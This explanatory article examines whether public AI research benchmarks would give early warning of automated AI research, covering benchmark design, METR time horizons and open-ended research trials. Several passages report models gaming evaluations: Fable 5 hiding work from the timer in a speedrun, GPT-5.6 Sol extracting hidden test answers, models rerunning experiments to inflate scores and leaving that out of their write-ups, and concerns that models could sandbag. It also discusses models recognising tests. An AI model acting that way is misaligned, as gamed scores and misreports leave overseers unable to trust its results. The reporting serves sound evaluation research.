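# Whether public research benchmarks would lead or lag the onset of automated AI research

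## The two dates being compared, and how a lead or a lag is worked out

Public research benchmarks test whether AI systems can do parts of the work of AI research. Each has a fixed set of research or engineering tasks and a rule for scoring them, so people can compare systems. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already use those models to help build the next ones, and they aim to hand over much more of the work. Outsiders who want advance warning of this change can compare the date a passing score on a benchmark becomes public with the date AI's part in research reaches some stated level. The benchmark leads if the score comes first and lags if it comes later, in which case outsiders learn of the change after it has happened.

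The argument for a long lead is that benchmark tasks need clear instructions, a modest computing bill and answers that someone can grade, and such work is probably the easiest part of research for AI to learn. Benchmarks leave out less clearly defined work, such as deciding which problem deserves six months of a team's time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* likens this choice of tasks to searching under the streetlight. Its example is GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic job tasks that hundreds of experts helped to build. Models beat it shortly after its release. On this view, models will pass the public tests years before AI can run a laboratory's research, and even then the laboratory will need time to reorganise around it.

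Public benchmarks could lag the onset of automated AI research because a laboratory's own staff use a new model before the public does, with private tools and more computing power than an outside tester can usually afford. The laboratory also strongly influences when a score comes out. If the model is good enough to speed up research, it can help produce a stronger successor while the public rankings still show older systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes such a scenario, in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside.

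These arguments can both be true, because a test can be far easier than research and still have its results come out late. Whether benchmarks lead or lag depends on how long each delay lasts and on what counts as AI having taken over AI research.

### What AI research consists of, and what a benchmark tests

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that goes into making better AI models, from choosing ideas to running experiments and training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the model's training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work into stages, in which people come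 up with ideas and rank them, design experiments, run them and analyse the results. Running a large experiment can itself involve spreading it over many machines, watching for signs of failure and intervening while it runs.

Toner and colleagues rank the tasks roughly from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. When they wrote, several benchmarks covered engineering and a few covered experiments, but they knew of none for ideation or strategy. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still described most benchmarking as narrow in scope, though it held that a comprehensive suite of AI R&D benchmarks would be a leading indicator of runaway progress. It named realism and cost as the obstacles, because the research that matters most happens inside companies that outsiders cannot see into,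 and repeating it at full scale takes many expensive chips.

A research benchmark gives an AI system instructions, the code and data for a task, and usually a limit on time or computing. A scoring rule turns the result into a number. In CORE-Bench, for instance, the system receives the material behind a published paper and is tested on whether it can reproduce the findings. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic notes that the ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. The pass mark therefore has to be set in advance, for example at a skilled human's score or at the highest score the faulty questions allow.

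The system that takes the test is usually an agent, which is a model inside a scaffold. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working, so it can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again. A bare model only returns text, so somebody else has to run any program it writes. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

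A score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold and computing budget. Chan and colleagues warn that results can depend on the scaffold, which makes scores from different set-ups hard to compare. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that fairly simple scaffold improvements would make models significantly more useful than they were in widespread public use, so the same model might pass a test in its developer's laboratory but fail it elsewhere.

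### Onset at which level?

Onset is the date on which AI's part in research first reaches a stated level. The term means very little unless that level is given. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball doubted that the automation of AI research would "happen" as one recognisable event, and thought it was in some sense already under way.

At the level of assisted acceleration, human researchers using AI make progress at least twice as fast as before. This refers to the progress of the whole laboratory, which can differ a good deal from uplift, or how much more one person gets done with AI than without it. Anthropic was near this level by autumn 2026, when the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the previous year's pace with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using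 AI to speed up its own development*.

A laboratory reaches a higher level when agents finish most research tasks without human intervention, though people still set the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks its own work is probably heading there.

Full automation is the level at which AI could carry on the research without human researchers, but this leaves open how well AI would have to do it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, draws the line at the point where firing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the figure is fairly arbitrary, and places this threshold among three other markers. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can make any progress at all alone, even with great difficulty. It reaches "parity" when removing it would slow research more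 than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed research up.

The choice among these milestones can move the date by years. Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The dates are also hard to observe. No company will fire its researchers to test whether AI can do without them, and Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed because nobody would hand research over to agents that could barely do it.

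Recursive self-improvement (RSI) broadly means AI systems improving the process that builds their successors. Anthropic defines it much more strictly in *When AI builds itself*, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. A company can be well past assisted acceleration and still truthfully report no RSI in this sense.

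Failure to distinguish the levels has already weakened a safety assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was very low, but found the supporting argument inadequate, partly because it did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

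The same confusion can make one benchmark look both early and late. Suppose a laboratory's pace doubles in March, a passing score on a difficult benchmark becomes public in June, and full automation follows three years later. The benchmark lagged assisted acceleration by three months and led full automation by three years. Whether it "gave warning" depends on which level the person asking has in mind.

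### The formula

The first model to pass the benchmark starts work inside its laboratory on date *t*. Given *t*, three delays determine the two dates.

- *D*, the disclosure delay, is the time from the model's first use inside its laboratory to the publication of its benchmark score. The public sees the score at *t + D*.
- *G*, the capability gap, is the time from the first model that passes the benchmark to the first system able to do the research at the stated level. That system exists at *t + G*.
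- *A*, the integration delay, is the time from having a capable system to research being done with it at the stated level. Onset comes at *t + G + A*.

The lead is the date of onset minus the date of the public score:

**Lead = (*t + G + A*) − (*t + D*) = *G + A − D***

The starting date drops out. A positive result is advance notice and a negative one is a lag.

Suppose that the model starts work on 1 January, that *G* is 12 months, *A* is 3 and *D* is 4. The score comes out on 1 May. A system able to do the research exists the following January, and the laboratory has it working at the stated level by 1 April. The lead is 12 + 3 − 4 = 11 months. If the disclosure delay stays at 4 months but *G* is 2 and *A* is 0, onset comes on 1 March and the score still comes out on 1 May. The lead is then 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, a lag of two months. The benchmark lags in the second case because a system able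 to do the research exists after only two months and the laboratory has it working at the stated level immediately.

If neither *G* nor *A* is negative, the lag cannot exceed the disclosure delay, *D*. For example, if a laboratory publishes four months after first use, the benchmark can lag by at most four months. If the capability gap is five years, a few months of secrecy hardly matter. The disclosure delay determines whether benchmarks lead or lag only when the other two delays are short, so people who disagree about the answer are often disagreeing about *G*.

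The delays can also change. If AI doubles the pace of research, a capability gap that would have lasted 12 months lasts about 6, and the 11-month lead in the example shrinks to 5. The disclosure delay could grow at the same time. Toner and colleagues point out that a company that depends on automated research for its competitive edge may keep its best model to itself for longer. If *D* also rises from 4 months to 8, the lead falls to one month.

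This formula is this reference's own simplification, and real cases will be less tidy. A rival may publish a passing score first, which would make the public signal earlier than the formula implies. If the benchmark does not exist when the model starts work, *D* must include the time it takes to build one. Engineers can prepare tools and procedures before a capable model arrives, which can bring *A* close to zero. For full automation, which is defined by what AI could do, *A* covers the time the laboratory needs to set the system up so that research could continue without its staff.

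### When the capability gap is negative

The capability gap is negative when a system can do the research at the stated level before any model passes the test. This happens if passing the test requires something that automating the research does not.

Operating a mouse and keyboard is a possible case. Toner and colleagues mention that frontier models struggled with it, and that people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools. If a research benchmark made agents work through an ordinary desktop screen, a laboratory whose agents type commands directly could automate the same research while every model was still failing the test. If the capable system came six months before the first pass, with *A* at 2 months and *D* at 4, the lead would be −6 + 2 − 4 = −8 months, a lag twice as long as secrecy alone could produce.

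A more important case arises when benchmarks test agents without people. Chan and colleagues list this among the limits of current benchmarks, since teams of people and AI may better reflect how laboratories will use AI. Assisted acceleration doesn't require an agent that can carry a project from idea to result. A researcher can supply the idea, notice when the work goes wrong and leave the rest to the AI. *When AI builds itself* describes roughly this position: Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps, yet AI already made Anthropic move much faster. AI could therefore have sped up the laboratory before passing a benchmark on choosing research directions. For full automation, the same benchmark might have a positive gap, because the AI would then have to choose the directions itself.

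This complicates the obvious remedy for easy tests, which is to write harder ones. Making tests harder shortens the capability gap, and past a certain point the gap becomes negative for the lower levels of onset.

### An early signal and a useful warning

A long lead is not much use to someone who does not know how long it is. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. Anyone who took that score as a sign of capable AI was early and could not tell by how many years. Chan and colleagues see the same weakness in AI R&D benchmarks, because raw scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is.

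Suppose *A* is 3 months, *D* is 4 months, and *G* is known only to be between 6 months and 5 years. The formula then puts onset between 5 and 59 months after the score is published. A government that needs a year to pass a law cannot tell from this whether it has time. Once the test has saturated, its scores stop changing, so they cannot narrow the range. A different test with a lead of 13 to 15 months would be more useful to that government, even though its signal might come years later than the first test's.

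Estimating *G* properly would require past cases in which a benchmark saturated and the stated level of automation followed, but there are no such cases for full automation. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one rung of their ladder to the next. They also think there may be little evidence about the top rungs until shortly before full automation.

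In 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra instead asks for a real-world measure before anyone warns that automation has begun, and names observed productivity, above all inside the leading AI companies. But productivity rises only after people have put the AI to work. Toner and colleagues therefore class such inside information as a trailing indicator and benchmarks as a possible leading one, "because capabilities precede adoption". Whether inside information leads or trails depends on which level of automation counts as the onset. A measured doubling of a laboratory's pace comes too late to warn of assisted acceleration, but it might still come well before full automation.

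## How research benchmarks are built and why scores reach the ceiling early

Benchmark designers determine much of the capability gap, *G*, when they choose tasks. To compare many models affordably, they need tasks that a program can grade and that take a few hours on a few chips. A single agent must also be able to do each task alone, and someone must already know what a good result looks like. These requirements are sensible, but much AI research doesn't meet them.

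### What each requirement leaves out

Programs grade the attempts because there are too many for a small team to read closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts at every task for each model, or about 1,000 attempts in all. A program can check whether code passes a set of tests, or how accurately a network labels pictures, but not whether an experiment was worth running. METR has conceded that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements, in a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, a broader attack on the method. The benchmarks therefore leave out choosing the question and most of the work of deciding what an ambiguous result means.

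The time limit excludes slow projects. If a task has to end within a day, it can't include problems that take weeks to appear, such as a mistake in the first week that spoils the data but isn't discovered until the fifth. The computing limit excludes anything that happens only at scale. Fine-tuning GPT-2, a small and old language model, fits easily into a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts that task with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success.

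METR's tasks also differ from work in a laboratory. According to METR's own description, which Witkin quotes, they involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require economical use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent that crashes its program ten times in such a test loses a few minutes, while crashing a laboratory's main training run ten times wastes a great deal of money and delays everyone waiting for the chips.

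A score also has to be compared with something, such as a human's time, an existing record or the figures in a published paper. This favours problems that people have already solved. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the most accurate predictions, so the old leaderboards supply the human scores. In PaperBench, agents must rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and an AI grader marks each attempt against a detailed rubric. CORE-Bench makes this easier by supplying the code. In all three, the agent works on a question that someone else has chosen and shown to be answerable.

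RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR released in 2024, relaxes one of these restrictions. According to Second Thoughts, most human experts can "make progress" on these problems in a full eight hours. The problems are closer to research than questions with one right answer, since the agent has to keep deciding what to try next. But the designers still choose the problem and the measure of progress, and eight hours is a short time in research. Newer tests such as RSI Bench and InnovationEval are meant to be closer to a whole project.

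### Checking the tests against a list of research tasks

A list of what AI researchers do would make it easier to say how much the tests miss. Epoch AI published a first attempt at one in June 2026. Its staff divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, then rated how far current AI automates each task. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing, 2 means it speeds up parts of the task while a human directs and reviews everything, 4 means it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, and 5 means it needs little or no human involvement.

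One of the six categories is operations, and it shows how much a small test can differ from the job. People who do this work watch training runs for problems and fix them, keep large clusters of chips working, and keep finished models available to users. A coding benchmark gives some evidence of whether an agent can write the code for an experiment, which is also among the tasks, but very little evidence of whether it would notice that a run on thousands of chips was going wrong.

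Epoch AI wants people to compare scores with the list, so that when a score rises they can see which parts of the job the improvement covers and which it does not. They could also track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated over time. Both uses depend on the ratings, which Epoch AI admits are quite subjective.

The list could also make automation look further off than it is. AI agents may never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they have other ways to pass on what they have learned, so a benchmark may lose nothing by omitting memo-writing. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. A laboratory could then automate its research while many items on the list still had low ratings, and *G* would be shorter than the list suggested.

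### Why models master gradable tasks first

Tasks that are easy to grade are usually easy to train on as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a quick, reliable way to grade each attempt. Benchmark designers want the same thing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. By selecting gradable tasks, designers therefore select those on which models are likely to improve fastest.

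A developer can widen the difference by training on problems that resemble the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. A company could train its model on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems and noticeably raise its result with one or two extra successes. Even without leaked answers, the model would get better at that kind of task, but its score would become a poorer guide to how well it does other kinds of task.

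Scores on general knowledge tests had already reached a ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to astronomy. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much higher by answering correctly. Differences among the leading models' scores may be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting them.

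Tests of AI research reached the same condition soon afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic described all of its AI R&D evaluations as close to saturation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks. Seven months later, the company had still not reached recursive self-improvement by its own strict definition. Its tests had therefore nearly reached their ceiling well before that level, and could measure very little of the remaining progress towards it.

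### How METR turns successes into a time horizon

METR wanted a scale that could still measure progress after individual tests had saturated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Hours of human work can cover both a trivial question about programming syntax and a day's engineering, whereas percentages on different exams are hard to compare.

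METR measures a task's length by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of four and nine hours would give a task length of six hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has more than a hundred tasks from RE-Bench, HCAST (another METR collection) and a set of shorter software jobs.

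A long task also has to be one piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In symbols:

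**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. With invented values of *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1, the model has an 88% chance of succeeding on a one-hour task and a 12% chance on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about an hour and a half.

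The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

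The human times may be inaccurate too. METR's contractors start without an employee's background, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers and thinks its times probably overstate how long professionals take to do equivalent work. For automated research, the relevant comparison is with a laboratory's own staff, who already know the code. A model with an eight-hour horizon can probably replace less than eight hours of their work.

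Witkin goes much further, arguing that the graph "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. A biased sample would distort the length of the horizons more than their trend. If METR's contractors take twice as long as typical experts on every task, every model's horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. The objection that the tasks are contrived is harder to answer. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

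### When a model solves the longest tasks

METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The last estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

The scale has no maximum, but METR has a limited number of long tasks. Estimating *h* requires both tasks that the model solves and longer ones that it fails. If a model solved every task, the fit would keep improving as *h* increased, so the data would set no upper limit on *h*. The estimate becomes very imprecise well before that point, because the position of the whole curve then depends on a handful of failures.

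Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often had to guess how long humans would need for the longest tasks. In January, when it introduced the current suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could turn an estimate of about 14 and a half hours for Opus 4.6 into eight or 20. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. In May 2026, when the method was 14 months old, METR added a notice to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

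Adding longer tasks is the obvious fix, but it is expensive because METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, by Lee's calculation. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $800,000, even if nobody gave up halfway. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test.

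METR extended the range anyway in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original data had shown a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Lee, assuming a similar pace, had calculated in April 2026 that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027.

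Faster progress also shortens the useful life of a new suite. If its longest tasks are four times the current horizon, the horizon will reach them after two doublings, which take 14 months at the old pace and about seven at the new one. At the new pace, a team that needs half a year to write tasks and recruit people to be timed on them would finish the suite shortly before the horizon reached its longest tasks.

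In its update, METR also tested models on some of the work that automatic grading leaves out. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers scored. The researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is ordinary AI R&D work, so this is direct evidence that models can handle a week of checkable engineering while still failing at a part of research that depends on judgement. However, the result rests on the opinions of one organisation's staff about their own speciality, and the test will be slow to repeat because they have to score every answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought that a fuller understanding needed much more work.

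### Errors that move the signal

A model sometimes passes a benchmark without being able to do the tasks, and a model that can do them might deliberately fail. Errors that raise scores bring the public signal forward, so the benchmark appears to give more notice than it should. Scores that are too low delay the signal and can make a benchmark that would have led the onset of automated research lag it instead.

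The CIFAR speedrun shows how scores become too high. Contestants train a neural network to label small pictures with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible on one A100 chip. In a 2026 trial, three AI models had five attempts each to beat the record of 1.98 seconds, with 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered training on shrunken pictures first and moving to full size later, but neither beat the record. Claude Fable 5 tried this and it worked. The technique was familiar from contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public record of this one.

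The test's own timing showed a 22% improvement for Fable. Fable had moved preparation out of the timed part of the program, inserted an untimed 60-second pause so that the chip could cool down, and submitted work repeatedly in the hope of landing on a faster machine. After an audit removed these tricks, its best attempt showed a 7.6% improvement, at 1.83 seconds. Fable's contribution to research was real, but the automatic score overstated it about threefold.

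The same trial had a separate problem with contamination, which occurs when material from a test, or its solutions, ends up in a model's training data. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had memorised an older winning solution, and Fable had memorised the newest. The testers therefore could not start all three from a basic network and compare how far each got, because the models would have been recalling different solutions. Contamination raises scores without any matching improvement in research ability, and a test with a public leaderboard is especially exposed to it.

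Graders can also accept work that nobody would use. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and accepts a change if the project's tests pass. In March 2026, METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes from recent agents, a result listed in METR's *Notes*. Further prompting or human feedback might make some of those changes acceptable, but without it the score overstates how useful the agents are.

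Faulty questions have the opposite effect when the people setting a pass mark don't allow for them. A policy triggered by a score of 95% on MMLU would never take effect unless a model cheated, because errors in the questions put the ceiling at about 93%. The same could happen with a research benchmark whose grader rejected correct solutions. Scores would stall just below the pass mark while the models' abilities kept improving.

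Cheating can leave an evaluator with no usable score at all. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to discover what the hidden tests contained. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

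| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI R&D. The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures may well be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for exploiting flaws in the test. The usual rule therefore risks a late signal, while counting cheating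 as success risks an early one. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

A model that recognised a test and had some reason to hide its abilities could fail on purpose, which would lower its score. Models are at least recognising tests more often. In November 2026, METR's researchers compared 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait.

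A model that recognises a test will not necessarily fail it deliberately. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes strategic underperformance as unlikely, though the review did catch many cases of cheating. The errors evaluators have documented so far mostly raise scores.

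How much underperformance would matter depends on where it happened. If the model also held back in its developer's laboratory, it would contribute less to research there, and both the onset and the rise in scores would come later. Public scores would be most misleading if the model worked at full strength for its developer and held back only when it recognised an outside test. Outsiders would then see a low score while the laboratory's research was already speeding up.

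## What agents do when given whole research projects

During 2026, several groups gave agents whole projects to measure the research ability that saturated tests miss. The agents usually got a question, a starting point and a budget, but no method. These projects cost much more than older benchmark tasks, so there are few of them. Agents did badly on most, so the results are the most direct evidence for a long capability gap, *G*.

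### Rediscovering a known method

Evaluators can set an open problem and still know what a good answer looks like by taking a published paper and removing its main idea. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) did this with five papers that won distinctions at 2025 conferences. The agent received each paper's data, its scoring scripts and the older methods the paper improved on. It then had to invent a better method, using a single GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI) for 12 to 24 hours and roughly $10 to $20 of model use.

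With OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs. That run also beat the solution in the original paper, so the agent could occasionally do excellent research, but not reliably. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which apply the same method to different data or settings. Results stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

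Award-winning papers are a demanding standard. Teams often worked on them for months, and the ideas that failed mostly went unpublished. A human researcher with one GPU and one day would probably fail at most of these tasks too.

In InnovationEval, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave agents far more computing power. The agents had to find a new way to train language models that would match the gains from a recent paper they had never seen. That paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method, which means it improves a model that has already learned from a very large amount of text.

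Reinforcement learning usually trains a model only on whether each attempt succeeded, so on a hard problem the model learns nothing until its first success. SDPO also uses feedback from failed attempts, such as a program's error message. With this feedback added to its input, the model predicts again which word or symbol should come at each point in the attempt. Training then moves the predictions it makes without the feedback towards these better-informed ones.

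OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, at least 125 times the allowance in ResearchGym, and no internet access. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline. Sol's improved on it slightly, apparently by copying older methods Sol had access to. On a generous reading, Sol's method gave 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure was 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task's rules.

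Both models described their results as better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model from different points in training. It mentioned the reruns briefly in its write-up, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol left them out. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes fabricated research results, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. A laboratory using such agents needs people to check everything they report, which reduces the time it saves.

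Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and they showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but did not mention SDPO in its submission. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also ran Fable 5 again and gave it the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models struggled to carry out the idea as well as to come up with it.

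The paper dates from January 2026, and by October the newest models had already been trained on it. This version of InnovationEval therefore worked as a test of discovery for about one generation of models. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test, but each repetition will need a new paper and a lot of computing and checking.

### Answering a question before its paper is public

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used papers that were not yet public to avoid memorised answers. In each test, called a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors then review the agent's output.

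Some earlier projects instead sent AI-written papers to anonymous conference reviewers. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. This is fairly weak evidence of research ability, because reviewers at AI conferences are overloaded, inconsistent, and much easier to fool than authors who have spent months on a question. NeurIPS, a leading conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

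The shadow evaluations used research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was whether people can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a solution and helped set a sufficient budget. Claude Opus 4.8, in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits, web access and several AI reviewers for its drafts.

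Both sets of authors rejected the results, with these scores:

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering surprisingly well. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the experiments. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The reviewers were also impressed by the literature searches and found the agents' first hypotheses similar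 to their own early ideas.

Both agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent used small or artificial datasets to evaluate six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the desired kind could work. Its reviewer called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. David Africa, who reviewed the personality traits paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

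The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the two runs spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available to each. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

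A poor scaffold might explain some of this. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article, an outside expert says that tighter constraints on the agent would solve part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the accuracy-alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and adding a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, so it couldn't use the nearly 100 hours it had left. It found a more realistic dataset than Opus did, but its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it made no new contribution.

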